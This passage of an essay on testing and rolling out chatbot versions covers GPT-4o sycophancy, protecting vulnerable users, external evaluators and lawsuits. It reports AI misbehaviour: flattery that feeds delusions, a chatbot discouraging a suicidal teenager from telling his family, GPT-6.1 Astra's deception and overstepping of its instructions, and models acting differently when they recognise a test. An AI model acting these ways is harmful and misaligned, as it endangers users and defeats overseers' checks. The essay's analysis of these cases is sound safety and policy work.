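The positions were reversed in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe two outside assessments. Stanford psychiatrists, working with the family media group Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and gave advice more specific to the user's condition. But it couldn't pick up harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT laboratory found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

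When the old version is the more dangerous one, a slow rollout can do far more harm than an experiment that keeps some users on the old version. Suppose the old version leads 2 users in 10,000 a month into a serious medication error and the new one leads 1. On a service with 500 million users, each week that everyone stays on the old version causes nearly 12,000 extra errors. Keeping a control group of 235,000 people on it for a month causes about 24 extra errors.

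The developer should still start with a small stage, in case the new version has other faults. It should then widen access quickly, on less evidence than it would require if the old version were sound. If it lacks the computing power to move everyone at once, it could give priority to the users whom the old version endangers most. A lottery would be a fair way to choose among the rest, as Bradford Hill thought it was when streptomycin was scarce.

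A company can keep users on the old version as a control group only while it is an open question which version is better for them. These users already had the old version, but once the new one is ready, the company is choosing to withhold it and continues to supply the old one every day. If experts agree that the old version is worse for people in acute distress, the company should remove those people from the control group, but it can continue the comparison with users for whom the question is still open.

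Some people wanted to keep the riskier version. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, recounts that OpenAI planned to shut down GPT-4o when GPT-5 launched. Users protested, and within days Altman agreed to keep it for paying customers. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. Users protested again, and some tried to recreate GPT-4o themselves.

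OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this could be about 100,000 people, based on 100 million daily users. If the company meant 0.1% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week, the number was about 800,000.

Unlike people in a silent A/B test, these users knew which version they were getting and had asked for it. A company needs a better reason to override that choice than that most people have switched to another version. Fondness for a chatbot doesn't prove that it is harmful. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought that some isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practising social skills with one. She also warned that losing it could feel like losing a friend.

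People who are attached to a model are badly placed to notice if it is feeding a delusion, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that it isn't. After the HH episode, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. GPT-4o's most devoted users stayed satisfied for most of a year after a safer model came out, so that measure would have strongly favoured the old model.

On balance, OpenAI was entitled to retire GPT-4o, and probably should have restricted it earlier for people who showed signs of crisis. It owed other users a plain account of the risks, generous notice, and help with the change. Keeping the model only for paying customers was its least defensible decision, because the company then earned money from an attachment it had reason to worry about. Withdrawal also has limits, because some people are building their own imitations of GPT-4o, which would probably lack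 the protections OpenAI had added to ChatGPT.

Commercial pressure worked against the safer model as well. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again. Customers can now give it a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". That respects people's preferences, but someone who is losing touch with reality may well choose the personality that agrees with them most.

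### When the risk falls on a few

Most people who used HH for a weekend probably came to no harm. Altman concluded from the events of 2025 that serious problems could arise for a very small percentage of users in fragile mental states.

The share of users at risk is small, but its size is uncertain. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. Another 0.15%, about 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though the two groups may overlap. These figures don't show that the chatbot caused the problems, since any population of 800 million includes many people who are ill.

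Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be underestimating the danger. They thought the most vulnerable people were those prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population. If so, 40 million to 120 million users were at greater risk, roughly 70 to 200 times the number who showed signs of psychosis or mania.

Software that looks for distress can find people who already show signs of it and move them to a safer version, but it can't identify someone who seems well today and will believe next month that a chatbot has revealed the secrets of the universe. If the vulnerable group is as large as the professionals suggest, a company has to make the version itself safe for them rather than rely on screening them out of a test, even if most users would prefer something more flattering.

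Choosing the safer version usually disadvantages most users only slightly. Users who enjoy extravagant praise lose a little pleasure if the model is more sober, but a person who stops taking medication because the model praised the idea could lose far more. The decision is harder when the feature that endangers a few users is valuable to others. A warm manner, for example, might help many anxious people ask about symptoms they would otherwise hide. The company then needs to find out which part of the warmth causes harm, and a model that is kind without being credulous may serve both groups.

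A developer also has to look for the harm. In spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, so the company couldn't have set a useful stopping rule for those harms. It now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and parents can receive alerts. Such searches intrude on very private conversations, and a company should use the results only for safety.

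OpenAI also had some reason to distrust its main measure of success. With researchers at MIT, it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the product daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. HH had won partly because people came back, and this finding undermines the assumption that people who come back every day are better off. It doesn't prove that heavy use is harmful, since lonely people may use a chatbot more.

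Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, found in 2020 that the company's technology sometimes gave disturbing answers about eating disorders and suicide. She told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI should have given this long-standing warning about an identified group of users more weight than a recent impression of one version's tone.

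### Telling people and putting things right

Someone who quit a job on Saturday after HH encouraged it would still have been unemployed on Tuesday, when GG was back, and might still have believed the advice was sound.

OpenAI published two explanations within about a week of the release, but most people don't read company blogs. OpenAI could have used a short message inside ChatGPT to tell everyone who had used HH that the model had been too ready to agree, and to suggest getting a second opinion on any important decision they had made with its help.

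For a fault this broad, notifying everyone seems the better choice, although a warning to hundreds of millions of people might mostly alarm those who had only asked for recipes. Limiting the message to people who had discussed health, money or relationships would be more intrusive, because the company would have to scan users' conversations to find them. For a narrow fault, such as wrong doses for one medicine, the company should find the people who asked about it and contact them directly.

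Repair is more difficult because the company often can't tell whether its model caused the harm. Governments have sometimes got around this problem with medicines. The United States, for instance, compensates people for certain vaccine injuries without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. An AI company could similarly set aside money for people harmed in tests and have independent assessors judge the claims. It could start with clear cases, where the model is on record giving dangerous advice and the user followed it. It could also correct the advice, pay for care, and give the family the relevant records without making them sue. The company could do all this without admitting that the test itself was wrong.

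### OpenAI's promises and GPT-6.1 Astra

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good, and sixteen months later it gave up a major launch.

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that people had expected a large improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help, so OpenAI probably gave up something valuable.

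Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that OpenAI will now stop a launch when it considers a version's behaviour unacceptable. It is weaker evidence about what would happen to another version like HH. GPT-6.1 Astra scored badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, whereas HH did well on its tests and worried only some of the people who had talked to it. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra could also have cost OpenAI money, because business customers don't want a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. Users liked HH and came back to it. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra therefore didn't test the promise made in 2025, which was about holding back a version that people like.

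Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't make it. The HH episode supports him, because OpenAI had the same power to decide then and released the model when its figures looked good. A public body might be slow, and it would need staff who could judge a model in days. But even requiring developers to report unresolved internal warnings to such a body would make those warnings harder to ignore.

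On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for developers to write structured safety documents before they continue training their most advanced models. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation, though OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration. A similar document for a user test could state who had warned about a version, how the company investigated, and why it decided to go ahead.

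OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, puts its strongest measures on containing models during research. According to 日本時事新聞, training runs have no internet access, and OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Restoring GG took about 24 hours. The comparison is a little unfair, because halting a research job is easier than replacing a model that hundreds of millions of people are using. Still, if OpenAI can build a 35-second stop for research, it could also prepare a quick switch to a safe version for conversations about health or suicide.

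OpenAI also has a section on incident response and disclosure in that document. In 2025 it promised to announce ChatGPT updates "whether 'subtle' or not". If Codex users were right to suspect a silent test of GPT-6.2 Astra in autumn 2026, the company was not equally open with all its users, although the promise covered only ChatGPT.

### What outside assessors can check

The public did not learn until after the rollback that OpenAI's testers had doubted HH. Outsiders embedded in a company might learn of such doubts sooner.

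Until recently, outside testers often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this approach misses risks from the company's procedures and its own use of the model. Someone who tested the finished HH, for example, might have found the flattery, but not that the company had gone ahead despite a warning. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test.

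OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* each give the terms of their own agreement, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares all four.

| Assessor | What it examines | Would this work have caught HH? |
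|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Unlikely, since flattery isn't an attempt to escape control |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | Perhaps, if METR chose to look for sycophancy |
| Transluce (six weeks) | How well internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Quite possibly, because the lack of a sycophancy test was a visible gap |
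| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers | Perhaps, if the researchers knew what to search for |

The assessors would have had trouble publishing a warning like Model Behavior's. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence for a finding, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable. If an assessor working under these terms had heard about HH over lunch in April 2025, and OpenAI had declined to confirm it, the assessor could have reported the refusal but perhaps not what it concerned.

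Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give outsiders the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers have the same complaint.

Anthropic had made its own promise of independence first. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) then relayed a report that, until at least early October, both companies had wanted strict control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new ones. On 15 October it announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, would get access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow cuts to their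 reports but can't veto them. This arrangement is stronger than OpenAI's, at least for METR.

For people in an A/B test, the larger gap is in what the assessors study. OpenAI says its first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use, so they mostly end before the public is involved. None of the four assessors is tasked with checking who was in a test, what harm users in each arm reported, or whether a team objected. An assessor could do this with fairly limited access to the test plan, the number of harms in each arm, and the log of warnings. These records would reveal little about how the model was built, which is the secret companies most want to protect.

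### The lawsuits

People who believe a chatbot harmed them or a relative can also sue. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By the end of November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. By then, the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

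These cases are weak evidence about HH, because Raine's conversations about suicide began weeks before its release and HH was available for only a few days. They are more relevant to the versions that stayed in use for months, and to whether OpenAI looked hard enough for harm to vulnerable people.

A lawsuit is also a poor remedy for many of the harms that a test might cause. Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. If a new version raises the rate of a harm to *r* times what it was, the share of cases that the version caused is

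1 − 1/*r*

If a version doubles the rate of a harm, the chance that it caused any one victim's harm is exactly half. Suppose instead that a version raises serious medication errors from 1 to 1.5 per 10,000 users on a service with 500 million users. The number of errors rises from 50,000 to 75,000, so the version has caused 25,000 of them. Each victim has only a one in three chance of being among those 25,000, so none of them could win a case with statistics alone. Families need the records because they could win with a transcript in which the model recommends the wrong dose.

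The threat of a lawsuit may also discourage staff from putting concerns in writing. A Slack channel about sycophancy is useful to a plaintiff, so a company's lawyer might advise staff to raise such concerns by telephone. The company would then know less about its own models, and the advice might not help much in court. A company that had ignored a well-known risk would still have to explain why it hadn't tested for it. It would be in a much better position if it had records of a warning, a prompt investigation and a reasoned decision.
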